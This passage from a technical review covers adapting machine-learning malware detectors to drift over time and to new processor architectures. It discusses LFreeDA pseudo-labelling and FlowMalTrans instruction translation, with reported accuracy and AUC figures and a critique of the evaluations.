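The tests on dated malware also avoid the worst problem with alignment, because the share of malware was similar in the source (about 38%) and the target (44%). The difference was larger in a test on an older Microsoft collection, where malware made up about 55% of the source and 26% of the target, and the target included a family missing from the source. With perfect alignment, the error rates in these two domains would have to add up to at least 29%. Yet with 20 target labels, the detector was more than 98% accurate on the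 target, so training must have aligned the features only partly, unless the detector had become very inaccurate on the source. Partial alignment is plausible because Li and colleagues gave the alignment term a weight of only 0.1, and training on the target labels penalised harmful changes.

### Drift over time with no new labels

Without target labels, nothing stops the feature extractor from discarding information that matters only for target files. The first of three steps in *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) is meant to prevent this.

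One method turns each program into a small greyscale image and trains a network to describe it with two lists of numbers. The first list is trained to exclude information about the domain, as in ordinary domain-adversarial training, while the second may include it. Another part of the network reconstructs the image from both lists, and a penalty limits how much information the second list can hold, so the first has to keep most of what distinguishes one program from another. A malware classifier trained on the first list then gives every target file a pseudo-label.

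Next, the system discards doubtful pseudo-labels. It keeps a file only if the classifier is at least 95% confident and the file isn't among the 20% that fit their predicted class worst. On average, this kept 61% of the files and raised pseudo-label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%.

Finally, LFreeDA trains a new detector on control-flow graphs, using Li and colleagues' method with pseudo-labels in place of true target labels. LFreeDA uses the new files from the start, whereas ADAPT, the pseudo-labelling method in the previous section, trains on them only after its existing detector has labelled them.

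Li and Bertino extended the MalwareBazaar collection to December 2024 and tested five monthly updates. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the month before. LFreeDA averaged 82% accuracy and an F1, averaged over both classes, of 79%. Its accuracy was 7.6 to 12.6 points higher than that of two detectors that were not updated, and 2.8 to 4 points lower than that of two detectors retrained with true labels for all target training files. It therefore recovered roughly two thirds to four fifths of the accuracy that full labelling would have restored. It also matched the accuracy that Li and colleagues had reached with 300 labels, although over different months.

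About a third of the graph test files were malicious, so the baseline for these accuracies is the 67% that a detector would score by never raising an alert. The harmless files were the same undated ones as before, and the share of malware was again similar in source and target. A vendor whose training files are half malicious and whose customers' files are almost all harmless would face a much harder problem.

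LFreeDA did far worse on the seven families that had changed, with an accuracy of 52.9%. Li and colleagues report 83% with ten labels per class, though the two teams split the test data differently. Three of the families had fewer than 60 unlabelled files each, and even after filtering, only 77% of the pseudo-labels were correct.

Li and Bertino conclude that the method works best with at least 244 unlabelled files per class, but the evidence for that number is weak. They obtained it by splitting the eight classes at the 75th percentile of class size, which left only two classes above the split, one of them the harmless programs. The experiment suggests that larger classes do better, but it doesn't establish a threshold. In practice, the smallest classes would often be new families, for which a few true labels seem to help most.

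Adapted detectors can themselves be attacked, as Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*

### A change of processor

Researchers have tested adaptation to a new environment much less. In one of the few experiments, *FlowMalTrans* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a detector trained on one processor's instruction set to programs compiled for another. It leaves the detector unchanged and translates the programs into the instruction set the detector was trained on. Its target-domain data is ordinary open-source software, which can be compiled for any processor, so the translator needs no malware or labels.

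The translator treats each instruction as a few words and each block of instructions as a sentence. An encoder for the original processor turns a block into a list of numbers. A reversible function maps that list to a common form, and a second one maps the common form to the representation used for x86-64, the instruction set of most PCs. A decoder then turns that representation into x86-64 instructions. The system has no pairs of matching blocks to learn from, so it is trained partly by translating blocks to the other instruction set and back and comparing the result with the original.

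Hu and colleagues trained a malware detector on x86-64 programs and tested it on translated Linux programs for six other processor types. The table gives the AUC. The last column shows the AUC for detectors trained and tested on the original processor type, without translation.

| Processor type | Malware samples | Translated for the x86-64 detector | Best earlier transfer method | Detector for that type |
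|---|---|---|---|---|
| i386 | 1,740 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| ARM32 | 1,581 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| MIPS32 | 1,430 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.974 or 0.952 |
| PPC32 | 962 | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.849 or 0.949 |
| M68K | 545 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.790 |
| ARM64 | 128 | 0.965 | 0.910 | 0.705 |

The paper gives two different values for MIPS32 and PPC32 in the last column. For the other types, translation is nearly as good as a dedicated detector where malware samples are plentiful and much better where they are scarce. However, the ARM64 result is uncertain because only a fifth of the 128 samples were available for testing.

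Hu and colleagues also tried converting all programs to the common intermediate code of an existing analysis tool. A detector trained on x86-64 programs in that form had an AUC of only 0.79 on MIPS32. The earlier experiment with a common form had worked well on MIPS programs, so how well this simpler approach works seems to depend heavily on the detector and the data.

The choice of harmless programs may have made the task too easy. Hu and colleagues compiled all of them from a few open-source packages, while the malware came from the sharing site VirusShare. A detector could do well by recognising traces of their compiler, which a good translation might preserve. The test sets were also balanced and contained no packed malware. A high AUC also does not guarantee useful detection at a low false-positive rate, as the SOREL-20M test showed.

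### Other changes of environment

There is hardly any evidence for the other environments in the earlier sections. Kaya and colleagues tried invariant learning for sandbox-trained detectors, but they used traces from two sandboxes and none from users' computers, so they did not test what unlabelled endpoint data could add. Reategui and colleagues improved transfer in their disk experiments by using traces from more systems, but those traces were labelled.

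Unlabelled data would be easy to collect in both settings, but nearly all of it would be harmless, while malware makes up a large part of a typical training set. Aligning such a training set with customers' data would be a more extreme case of the 1,000-file example.
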